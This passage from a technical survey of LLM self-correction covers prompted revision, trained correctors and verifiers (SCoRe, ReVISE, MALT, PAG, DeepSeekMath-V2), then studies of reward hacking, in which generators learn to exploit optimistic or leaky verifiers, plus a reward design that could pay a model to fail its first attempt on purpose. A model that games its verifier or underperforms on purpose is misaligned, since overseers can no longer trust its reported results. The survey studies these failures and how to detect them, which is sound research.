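| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

The GPT-4 figures come from only 200 questions per test, so the first drop on GSM8K is eight questions. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also got worse, and accuracy fell with every variant of the review prompt that Huang and colleagues tried.

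Huang and colleagues traced earlier successes to how researchers had run the tests. Some studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so revision could never make a correct answer wrong. Under that rule, even a corrector that guessed a different option would raise the score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a sentence using a long list of words, and the feedback prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

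Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, reports significant gains both with and without outside information, especially on complex tasks. Gains were steadier with outside information. Zhang's study covers 29 open models, some of them trained to reason at length. One round of unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) likewise argues that the effect of self-correction depends on the task.

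A second pass helped one reasoning model and slightly hurt another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started at 79.5% on GSM8K and gained 6.5 points, fixing 48.1% of its wrong answers and breaking 4.2% of its correct ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, fixed 27 answers and broke 31. Those counts imply a break-even accuracy, where fixes and breaks would cancel out, of about 91.5%, just below its starting accuracy. About half of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's first attempts hit the token limit, so for many problems the second pass served as much to give it more time to think as to review its answer.

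The number of correct answers can also stay the same because a model never revises. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct answers both before and after the round because it kept its first answer whenever it had the choice.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests why stronger models might have lower recovery rates. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of those of a DeepSeek model, which more often set up the problem wrongly or made mistakes in logic. Slips are easier to catch on a second look than a wrong set-up is. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5's correction rate rose to 68%, while the DeepSeek model's stopped rising after the first round, at 20%. If this pattern is general, better models have fewer errors to fix, and those errors are harder to fix. Recent reasoning models also do much of their checking within the first attempt, which leaves fewer errors for a second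 pass to find.

Longer reasoning during revision does not reliably help. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested small models with and without reasoning training and found that, past some length, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy, including in self-correction. Pushing a model to change its answer can also lower accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five differently worded revision prompts on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, while forceful instructions to switch answers made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

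Choosing which answers to revise can help more than rewording the prompt. Zhang also trained classifiers to decide whether to revise, using only signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ when it kept every answer, 72.3% when it revised every answer and 86.0% with the classifier. But a classifier can also block useful revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with its classifier. Zhang treats these classifier results as exploratory because the records do not show for every case that the test data were separate from the tuning data.

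Huang and colleagues' finding therefore no longer holds for every model and task, and the early optimism doesn't either. Unaided revision lowered accuracy in nearly half of Zhang's cases, and a designer can't tell whether it will do so in a given system without measuring H and R. None of these studies covers the largest models of late 2026.

### Training a separate corrector

Prompting relies on whatever ability to revise a model already has. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, trained a separate model for the job instead, while leaving the generator unchanged:

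1. The generator writes several outputs for each training problem, and a program scores them.
2. The program pairs a worse output y with a better one y′ for the same problem.
3. The corrector learns to write y′ when it receives the problem and y.
4. The corrector's own outputs join the pool, and the process repeats.

Training draws each pair with a probability proportional to

exp(α × (v(y′) − v(y)) + β × s(y, y′)),

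where v is the score and s measures how similar the two outputs are. The first term favours large improvements and the second favours small edits. When outputs are simply right or wrong, every pair improves the score by the same amount, so only similarity matters. This trains the corrector to patch. In one example, the generator's program added up the time spent grooming dogs but left the total in minutes, and the corrector inserted a line dividing it by 60.

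The models are long obsolete, but the results show both the gains and the losses from a trained corrector. GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote correct programs for 8.57% of GSM8K problems. Applying the corrector to every program raised this to 21.26%, and applying it only to the wrong ones raised it to 24.22%. The corrector must have broken about a third of the correct programs to cause this difference of about three points. Accuracy still rose overall because the generator had written so few correct programs to begin with.

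The corrector also worked with a far larger generator. A version of GPT-3 went from 36.8% to 45.0% on the same problems with a corrector trained on GPT-Neo's errors, and to 45.9% with one trained on GPT-3's own errors. In these runs, Welleck and colleagues applied the corrector only to wrong programs. If it had revised every program and broken a third of the correct ones, the loss of about 12 points would have outweighed the gain.

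In a separate test on easier arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 81.8% when the corrector was trained and run with written feedback. However, the model that wrote the feedback had access to the correct solution, so the feedback may have revealed part of the answer.

### When the errors change

Moving Welleck and colleagues' corrector to a new generator lowered the GSM8K score by less than a point. The mismatch can be much more serious when one model learns both to solve and to correct, because training changes the errors it makes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* with a method they call Pair-SFT. They collected wrong and right solutions from a model and trained it to turn the wrong ones into right ones. The trained model got better at correcting the original model's first attempts but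 worse at correcting its own.

The programming results show the same gap. Pair-SFT raised the success rate for repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on a different test, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. A corrector can therefore do well on a fixed set of errors and still fail when it revises its own work.

Adding training examples in which both attempts were correct was meant to teach the model when to leave an answer alone, but it caused a different failure. On mathematics problems, the Pair-SFT model no longer corrected its wrong answers or replaced right answers with wrong ones, and it scored 55.0% on both attempts.

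RL avoids the mismatch because the model trains on its own latest attempts, but ordinary RL can fail in the same way. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded a correct second attempt, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not grow. The model can earn the full reward on training problems by getting the first attempt right and repeating it, and the reward doesn't favour learning to revise instead.

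### SCoRe: reinforcement learning over two attempts

SCoRe, the method Kumar and colleagues propose, discourages that shortcut. The model writes an attempt, is told that it may contain an error, and then writes a second attempt. It gets no verdict or written feedback, so it has to judge the first attempt itself.

Training has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can then improve its score only by revising better. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and the second also earns a bonus:

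bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁).

With α = 2, chosen here for illustration, the possible outcomes are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| right | right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Changing a correct answer to a wrong one now scores lower than failing twice. On these totals alone, however, the best strategy would be to get the first attempt wrong on purpose and then fix it. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this. The results show little sign of the strategy, since first-attempt accuracy rose in mathematics and fell by only 1.3 points in programming.

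The next table gives results on 500 competition problems for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that newer models have since overtaken. All figures are percentages of the 500 problems.

| Method | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

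Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points and raised the SCoRe model's by 4.4, a difference of 15.6 points. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The original model fixed about 10% of its wrong first attempts, and the SCoRe model fixed 14.5%. SCoRe mostly taught the model when not to revise. In a loop with a separate verifier, the verifier does much of that work, so SCoRe's gain overstates what the same training would add to a corrector that receives mostly failed paths.

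Both stages of SCoRe contributed. Second-attempt accuracy was 61.4% without the first stage and 62.6% without the bonus. RL on single attempts alone gave the highest first-attempt accuracy, 61.8%, but revision lowered it to 59.4%. Kumar and colleagues trained SCoRe for only one revision, so its value over many rounds is unknown.

### ReVISE: an explicit decision to revise

In SCoRe, the model's judgement of its first attempt is implicit in its revision, whereas *ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) has the model output one of two special tokens after each attempt, one to stop and one to revise. The probability of the stop token serves as a confidence score for the path.

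The model is trained with preference learning, which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one, instead of RL. PAG, a later method, uses RL to train one model in both roles. In the first stage of preference learning, the model learns to prefer the stop token after a correct path and the revise token after a wrong one. In the second stage, the preferred output after a wrong path is the revise token followed by the reference solution. This target is the same whatever the error was, so it doesn't directly teach the model to keep the good part of a failed path.

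ReVISE produced small gains. With Llama 3.2 1B, it solved 28.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 26.2% for training on filtered attempts. With Llama 3.1 8B, it solved 33.6% of competition problems, compared with 30.8%. Learning both skills at once gave only 22.6% on GSM8K. Learning them in two stages also improved the decision to stop or revise. A correct path received a higher confidence score than a wrong one 76% of the time, up from 71%, although the second stage slightly weakened what the first had taught. A verifier at that level would often send correct paths to be revised.

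### Is the limit in the verifier or the corrector?

Because SCoRe and ReVISE train one model to both judge and revise, their results cannot fully show which ability limits performance. To study the two separately, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) trained correctors from two small models, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B, and combined each with different verifiers in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*.

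To make training data, the small model compared one of its wrong solutions with a correct one and commented on each step. A program discarded comments with the wrong format or final answer. The model then tried to revise the solution using the remaining comments, and only comments that led to a correct revision stayed in the training set. About a quarter of Llama's GSM8K comments passed, and 9% of Gemma's. The corrector then learned to write a critique and a revision in one go, without seeing the correct solution. Its critique stopped at the first error. With true verdicts, stopping there gave 49.5% accuracy on development problems, compared with 46.4% when the critique covered every step.

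When the corrector was given correct verdicts on which answers were wrong, training raised its success rate at fixing wrong GSM8K answers from 4.0% to 14.0% for Llama and from 2.1% to 17.4% for Gemma. But Llama's own trained verifier flagged only 19.0% of answers for revision, although 62.8% were wrong. GPT-4 flagged 63.3%, and the corrector did much better with it as the verifier. Extra training data for the corrector also helped with a strong verifier but not with the weak one.

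Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the verifier is the main bottleneck. Their figures support this for the weak verifier, but the corrector was also limited. It left more than four fifths of the wrong answers uncorrected, even when it received all of them and no correct ones.

A verifier also affects the result through its feedback, and Wu and Raghunathan measured this effect separately. They ran the loop on their Hard mathematics problems with true verdicts, so no correct path was sent for revision, and varied only the feedback given to the corrector. The baseline feedback was only "Your solution appears to be incorrect". Feedback from the untrained verifier raised final pass@1 by 5.2 points over this baseline, and feedback from the self-trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

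Even imperfect feedback was therefore useful once the verdicts were right. In the ordinary loop, where the verifier also supplied the verdicts, training the verifier had raised pass@1 on the same problems by 6.8 points. Judging by the 3.2 points, better feedback seems to account for a substantial part of this gain, but the two figures come from different conditions, so one can't be subtracted from the other. True verdicts prevent the corrector from breaking correct paths and give it another chance at every wrong one, including those that a real verifier would have accepted.

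## Training the parts together, and what goes wrong

A part trained on its own can fit badly into the loop. A corrector may learn to repair errors that the generator no longer makes, and a verifier may write accurate feedback that the corrector can't use. Developers train the parts together to avoid these mismatches, but they then have to work out how much each part contributed to the loop's result. Any part trained to satisfy the verifier can also learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

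### Which part was at fault?

Suppose the verifier rightly rejects path B in the coat problem but locates the error in the wrong step, and the corrector follows this feedback and gets another wrong price. Training that lowered the probability of everything in this transcript would make the verifier less likely to give the correct verdict and the corrector less likely to follow feedback.

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains why ordinary training is not enough. The parts pass text to each other as discrete tokens, so backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers of a neural network, cannot continue from one part to another. Few datasets contain examples of good feedback or good revisions. The final answer provides only one right-or-wrong signal for everything the three parts wrote.

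### MALT: credit from a tree of attempts

MALT's models are long out of date, but its method deals with the credit problem directly. All three roles start as copies of one model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. For each training question:

1. The generator writes three paths.
2. The verifier writes three critiques of each path, which makes nine.
3. The corrector writes three revisions for each critique, which makes 27.
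4. A program compares the 27 final answers with the reference and gives each revision a value of 1 or 0.
5. The value of a critique is the average value of its three revisions, and the value of a path is the average value of its three critiques.

An output counts as good if its value is above 0.5. The table shows an invented example of three critiques of the same path.

| Critique | Correct revisions | Value | Label |
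|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | good |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | good |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | bad |

The path has a value of 0.67, so it is good too. Training compares outputs that had the same input. It pairs critiques 1 and 2 each with critique 3, and it pairs a correct revision with a wrong one based on the same critique. The corrector is therefore not penalized for a bad critique, because both revisions in a pair are based on it.

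Each copy first learns to reproduce the good outputs for its own role. The verifier and corrector then go through preference learning on the pairs. The generator skips this stage because further preference learning did not improve a model that had already had extensive preference training.

Scoring a critique by the revisions it leads to rewards useful feedback, which a reward for verdicts alone can't do. But three revisions are a small sample, so a critique that leads to a correct revision only 30% of the time still has a 22% chance of producing at least two correct revisions and being labeled good. The method can also give a wrong path a high value if the corrector usually repairs it, and the generator then learns to reproduce that path with its error.

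MALT raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 49.5% for a single attempt by the original model to 57.25%, and on GSM8K from 84.25% to 90.5%. MALT's scores come from running the three parts in sequence three times and taking a majority vote. The untrained parts, run the same way, scored 53.5% and 87.0%, so training added between three and four points. Without the vote, MALT scored 52.25% and 83.5%, about the same as the untrained parts. Motwani and colleagues attribute this to occasional hallucinations that the vote filters out. All three roles seem to have benefited from training, since replacing any one of them with its untrained version lowered the MATH score by two to three points.

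### PAG: one model, a separate reward for each role

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, train a single model with RL to switch between solving and checking. The model writes an attempt, checks it, and writes a second attempt unless it judges the first correct. During training, a program compares the answers with the reference. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if it is correct, and each check receives 1 if its verdict is right. The second attempt also receives the bonus from SCoRe, which rewards correcting a wrong answer and penalises making a correct one wrong.

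In most multi-turn RL, an early output gets some credit for rewards that come later. Jiang and colleagues removed that credit, so each output is reinforced only by the reward for its own turn. When they put it back, the model ended up labeling every answer incorrect.

The rewards explain why. Suppose a first attempt has probability p of being correct. Suppose also that a second attempt is correct 90% of the time after a correct first attempt and 15% of the time after a wrong one. Leaving out the bonus, accepting the first attempt earns p on average. Rejecting it earns

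(1 − p) + 0.9p + 0.15(1 − p),

where the first term is the reward for a right verdict and the rest is the reward for the second attempt. Rejection pays better unless p is above 92%. With a reward for the verdict alone, the threshold is 50%. A rejection buys another chance at a reward, even when the verdict is false.

Revising only after a rejection also mattered. When the model revised every answer, it soon learned to repeat its first answer, the same failure Kumar and colleagues had found with ordinary RL.

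The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Jiang and colleagues wrote their own version of SCoRe for the comparison.

| Training | First attempt | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 52.4 |
| RL on single attempts | 61.6 | 62.4 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| PAG | 62.2 | 65.2 |

Training improved the model's checks much more than its answers. The trained model accepted 91.2% of its correct answers and rejected 65.8% of its wrong ones, up from 52.9% and 4.4%. Both starting figures are so low that the untrained model probably often gave no usable verdict. At the trained model's rates, about 81% of the first attempts it accepted were correct. It rejected wrong answers on about 25 of every 100 problems, but revision raised accuracy by only three percentage points, so this model's corrector was weaker than its verifier.

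A newer method, *REVES*, avoids assigning credit across turns in a different way. It turns near-miss answers from the middle of a revision sequence into separate training prompts, some for revising an answer and some for checking one.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: paying for an honest assessment

MALT and PAG both need a reference answer, which a proof does not have. Shao and colleagues used their trained verifier to provide the reward instead. They had noticed that when a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the generator to write a proof Y followed by an analysis Z of that proof, with the reward

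R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z).

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is high when the generator's own score for the proof agrees with the verifier's and the issues the generator reports are real. The table gives the total reward in four cases, assuming that R_Z is at its maximum when the generator's analysis is accurate and zero when it is inaccurate.

| Proof | Generator's analysis | Reward |
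|---|---|---|
| complete | reports that it is complete | 1.00 |
| complete | reports a fatal error | 0.76 |
| fatally flawed | reports the error | 0.24 |
| fatally flawed | reports that it is complete | 0.00 |

If a generator produces a complete proof with probability p and always claims success, it earns p on average. If it assesses every proof accurately, it earns 0.24 + 0.76p, which is higher whenever p is below 1. Failing deliberately is still a poor strategy, because accurately reporting a flaw earns only 0.24. The reward therefore encourages the model to run its own small loop within one attempt, finding and repairing errors before it finishes the output.

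In each iteration, Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier, then started the generator from the verifier's weights and trained it on proofs. From the second iteration on, the verifier started from a model that could both generate and verify proofs. The final generator also checks the proofs when the system solves a problem.

Since the reward comes from a learned verifier, the generator could have learned to write wrong proofs that the verifier scores highly. Mathematicians therefore marked the highest-scoring proofs from an extensive search by the final system, and judged five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad completely solved. This rules out a generator that mostly wrote wrong proofs with high scores, but it doesn't show how often the verifier rewarded wrong proofs during training.

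### Verifier-in-the-loop training

Wu and Raghunathan freeze their self-trained verifier and train only the generator, which is also the corrector. In each episode, the generator writes a path, the verifier returns a verdict and feedback, and the generator revises, for several rounds. The reward depends only on whether the last path has the correct final answer, not on the verifier's verdict. If the verifier accepts a wrong path, the episode ends with no reward, so the generator gains nothing by misleading the verifier.

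The training started from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained with RL until it stopped improving. The extra training raised the accuracy of first attempts from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest. It would be expected to teach the model to use feedback, but the model had no obvious reason to improve its first attempts, since later rounds could repair a bad one. Using the same additional computation for standard RL brought no gain. When the verifier was also present at test time, the loop ended with a correct answer on 27.3% of the Hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the model that had the longer standard RL.

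A likely explanation is that feedback produces some correct revisions on problems where every attempt without feedback fails, so standard RL gets no learning signal. Some of what the model learns from these revisions may carry over to its first attempts.

The frozen verifier had learned from reference solutions, so its feedback might have passed on parts of them. Wu and Raghunathan ran a version in which the generator wrote its own feedback and no part of the system had access to reference solutions. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

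| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL only | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| In the loop, with the self-trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Most of the gain in first attempts came without reference solutions. The trained verifier made more difference in later rounds. These results cover only one small model and one training cycle. A natural next step would be to repeat the cycle, with the verifier learning from the improved generator's errors.

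### One shared model or several?

The four schemes divide the weights differently.

| Scheme | Weights that training changes | What earns credit | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALT | three separate copies, one for each role | outputs that mostly lead to correct revisions | reference answer |
| PAG | one shared model | correct attempts and right verdicts, each in its own turn | reference answer |
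| DeepSeekMath-V2 | verifier and generator in alternation, combined between iterations | a sound proof and an accurate analysis of it | learned verifier |
| Verifier-in-the-loop | generator only, which also corrects | a correct final path | reference answer |

A shared model needs less memory than separate ones, and what it learns in one role can help in another. PAG's first attempts were slightly more accurate than those of a model trained with RL on single attempts, so learning to check did not make its solutions worse. But training in one role doesn't always help in another. Jiang and colleagues found that SCoRe, which trains a model to revise but not to give verdicts, reduced the verdict accuracy of their smallest model from 30.3% to 8.2%. Wu and Raghunathan found that standard RL on solving problems improved their generator's checking only marginally.

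Sharing weights also lets the roles interfere, as in PAG's collapse. A model that checks its own work is likely to miss its own mistakes, and Lu and colleagues measured little gain from self-checking. Separate models avoid the interference, and a frozen verifier gives the generator a fixed target. But a frozen verifier keeps making the same mistakes, and it falls behind as the generator improves. None of these studies compares a shared model with separate models trained on the same data with the same amount of computation, so the evidence for choosing between them is still indirect.

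### Learning the verifier's mistakes

If the verifier accepts some wrong paths, RL reinforces them just as it reinforces correct ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, measure the problem with what they call the hacked share:

q = accepted wrong outputs / all accepted outputs.

Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 1 minus the verifier's precision. The generator learns from the verifier's verdicts, so q changes during training even if the verifier doesn't. If the verifier accepts a share A of all outputs, the share that is both accepted and correct is A(1 − q). Suppose A rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 50% to 60%. The average reward rises by ten percentage points, but the share of outputs that are both accepted and correct falls from 30% to 28%.

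The value of q depends on what counts as wrong. An answer checker may have a low q for final answers but a much higher one for reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, examined about 230,000 responses from one pass through its training data. It classed 8.9% of them as having the right answer but faulty reasoning.

Moya and colleagues analysed an idealised form of RL, with a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output, and identified two forces that change q. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted outputs, so a high q tends to rise further. The other force depends on the model. A change that makes correct outputs more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct outputs, or do the opposite. In their simulations with a simple model, reward and correctness rose together when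 q started at 0.1. Correctness rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

They also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, outputs, verdicts and everything the developer could compute from them. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with all accepted outputs correct in one and some wrong in the other. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, which are the same in both worlds, so the records are the same too. No monitor can tell the worlds apart without other information about correctness.

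They designed their language-model experiment to make the failure easy to produce. The verifier checked only part of the answer, and the prompts contained a shortcut for getting that part right. A small model, Qwen2-0.5B, first learned from a mixture of 30% correct, 30% accepted but wrong, and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of RL, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. By the formula, q had risen from 50% to about 98%.

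### Test suites that miss errors

Errors in ordinary training data are harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) measured their effect by training small models on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, usually with about three tests each. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and trained two versions of each model on the same 250 problems for the same number of steps. One version earned its reward from the original tests and the other from about 105 extra tests per problem.

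In the first group, about 15% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests. Some of these programs were correct, because some of the extra tests were faulty. An audit of all 2,821 such cases for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B confirmed that 47.57% were wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%), or about 7% of all rewarded programs. For two other small models, the confirmed shares were 45% and 63%.

These errors did little measurable harm. On new problems, the Qwen model trained on the original tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower than the one trained on the extra tests, and the upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have selected existing errors without teaching new ones. The models had at most 1.5 billion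 parameters and trained for 400 steps, and Zhang claims nothing about larger models or longer runs.

### Optimistic verifiers and an exact judge

Zhang could measure correctness only with a better test suite. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a program can compute the true score exactly. The model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request, and it cites the conditions that decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out every minimal set of conditions sufficient for each decision. The true score rewards citing the conditions that matter and penalises citing others.

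Qwen3-4B was trained with the exact verifier and with several degraded versions of it, and its true score was tracked throughout. The score was 0.731 before RL. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited conditions enough to settle the decision? | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Are the important conditions among those cited? | 0.692 |
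| Is the decision itself correct? | 0.714 |
| Exact, but misreads each condition 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Exact, but misreads each condition 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact, but works from rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model reads the citations | 0.865 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows are optimistic, meaning they score explanations above their true value on average. Neither penalises irrelevant conditions, and the model learned to cite more of them. In the first run of the second row, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every attempt the full reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps provided no signal.

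The verifier with a missing rule did no harm, although it often gave the wrong score. RL compares attempts within a group, so it depends mostly on their ranking. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore define selection error as the probability that a verifier ranks the worse of two outputs higher. In tests before training, the verifier in the second row had a selection error of 21%, and the one that checked only the decision had a selection error of 50%, the same as chance.

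In ten further runs with other software, settings and a second model, the verifier in the second row always lowered the true score relative to exact training, and in seven the difference was more than twice its standard error. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because the loss in these runs was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the planned tests explained why it was smaller.

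### How much error is harmless?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training can tolerate moderate verifier error. They trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and randomly reversed test results. Performance stayed within one percentage point of training with unaltered results at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%.

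Zhang cites this work for a tolerance of up to 15% noise, as do Arunkumar and colleagues. But Plesner and colleagues say that their figures do not establish a general threshold. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The type of noise also matters. In the main experiment, a program reversed the results of all the attempts at a problem together, or left them all alone. If each attempt's normal advantage is A and the program reverses the group with probability ε, the average advantage is

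(1 − ε)A + ε(−A) = (1 − 2ε)A.

At ε = 0.2, the update still points in the right direction on average, at 60% of its normal strength. Reversing results for individual attempts or individual tests lowered the final score more than reversing whole groups. At 10% noise, the score was 0.863 or 0.852, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 without noise. Most of these comparisons rest on only a few runs.

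In all these experiments, the program drew new random errors each time, whereas real verifiers tend to repeat theirs. Suppose a verifier errs at random 20% of the time. Over many attempts, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2, so training still favors the correct answer. If instead the verifier is perfect on 80% of problems but always accepts one particular wrong answer on each of the rest, that wrong answer always receives the same reward as the correct one, and further training does not average the error away.

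*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested the effect of repeated verifier errors on an arithmetic task. The errors slowed learning, stopped it early or made performance collapse, depending on their pattern. The overall error rate did not predict which would happen, and neither did the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, a common summary of a verifier's quality.

Repeated errors sometimes do little damage, as in Zhang's study. This may be because his errors were scattered, with each weak test suite letting through different wrong programs. In the experiments by Moya and colleagues and Arunkumar and colleagues, by contrast, one simple habit earned a reward on almost every problem. RL can reinforce a general habit far more easily than hundreds of unrelated mistakes. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, and a more capable model might find general habits that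 a small one misses.

The model's earlier training matters too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared model families under noisy rewards and other weak training signals, and linked success to how much relevant material a model saw before RL. After further pretraining on mathematics, Llama models behaved more like Qwen models, which had seen much more mathematics. A noise tolerance measured on Qwen models, as in the main experiment by Plesner and colleagues, may therefore be too high for other models.

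### False acceptances or false rejections?

The studies also disagree on which kind of error does more damage. Arunkumar and colleagues found that optimistic verifiers lowered the true score 2.3 times as much as pessimistic ones for the same selection error, after allowing for training steps that provided no signal. The ratio was 3.2 in their second set of experiments, but its interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. They also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, which found that false rejections did more damage when the errors were random on GSM8K. Plesner and colleagues tried unequal error rates and concluded that their design could not settle the question.

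False rejections harm training most when correct paths are rare. If 10% of paths are correct, a group of eight contains at least one correct path 57% of the time. If the verifier also rejects 40% of correct paths, only 39% of groups contain a correct path that gets rewarded, and the rest provide no signal unless the verifier accepts a wrong path. *TinyV* (2025) found that false rejections by answer checkers made RL less efficient in this way, and that reducing them improved the results.

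The findings are compatible if false rejections and false acceptances affect training differently. A false rejection mostly wastes a successful attempt. Random false acceptances are also mostly wasteful, because they don't consistently reward any particular behaviour. But repeatedly accepting the same kind of wrong answer changes what the generator learns to do, and more training can then make the result worse. False acceptances are therefore the greater danger when a verifier makes systematic errors, even though random false rejections may slow training more.

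### Retraining, testing and checkable rewards

One response is to keep improving the verifier. Shao and colleagues retrained theirs on the generator's newest proofs before each new round of generator training, which closes gaps in the verifier as the generator finds them. But the verifier would not learn to catch an error that the automatic labelling always misses.

Moya and colleagues argue that finding such errors requires information from outside the verifier. They added audits, which reveal whether an accepted output is correct. Each training update then also lowered the probability of the errors the audits had found, with an adjustment to avoid slowing the rise in accepted outputs. In the experiment where ordinary RL had ended at 2.2% correct, auditing every accepted output raised the figure to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The audits in that experiment were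 free and perfectly accurate, whereas expert checks of long proofs cost money and can be wrong.

Developers can also test a verifier before training starts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers to expose common programming mistakes in checkers. A deliberately loose mathematics checker accepted 83% of them. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter comparison of numbers cut it to zero. In a smaller test, a widely used open-source checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's strict format rules counted as wrong. A stricter alternative accepted none of them, but it could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for the first checker. The stricter checker rejected none of the 40 correct answers, though Ray warns that overly strict checkers can reject correct answers elsewhere.

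Such tests can predict where trouble will occur. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and recorded what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Problems with a higher share also tended to be those where wrong programs later earned a reward more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Arunkumar and colleagues found selection error more informative than average accuracy. Their language-model judge's scores looked too generous at the start of training, but it ranked explanations well, and training with it did no measurable harm. Both tests need a better judge to compare against, and neither predicts how much damage training will do.

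The most direct protection is to use the verifier only for feedback and assign the reward with a more reliable check. In verifier-in-the-loop training, bad feedback can waste a revision, but it can't earn a wrong final answer a reward. PAG has the same protection because it scores both the attempts and the checks on them against the reference. Since the final check covers only the answer, right answers from wrong reasoning are still rewarded. The protection is also unavailable for proofs in ordinary language, where the learned verifier is often the only way to score enough attempts for RL.

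## Running the loop: resample, revise, restart or stop

When a trained system works on a new problem, an ordinary program, often called an orchestrator, determines how many paths to start, which to keep, what text each model call receives, and when to revise, start again or stop. The basic loop revises every rejected path until the verifier accepts one or the rounds run out. Larger systems use different rules, which can make the same models perform much better or worse.

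### Three verdicts instead of two

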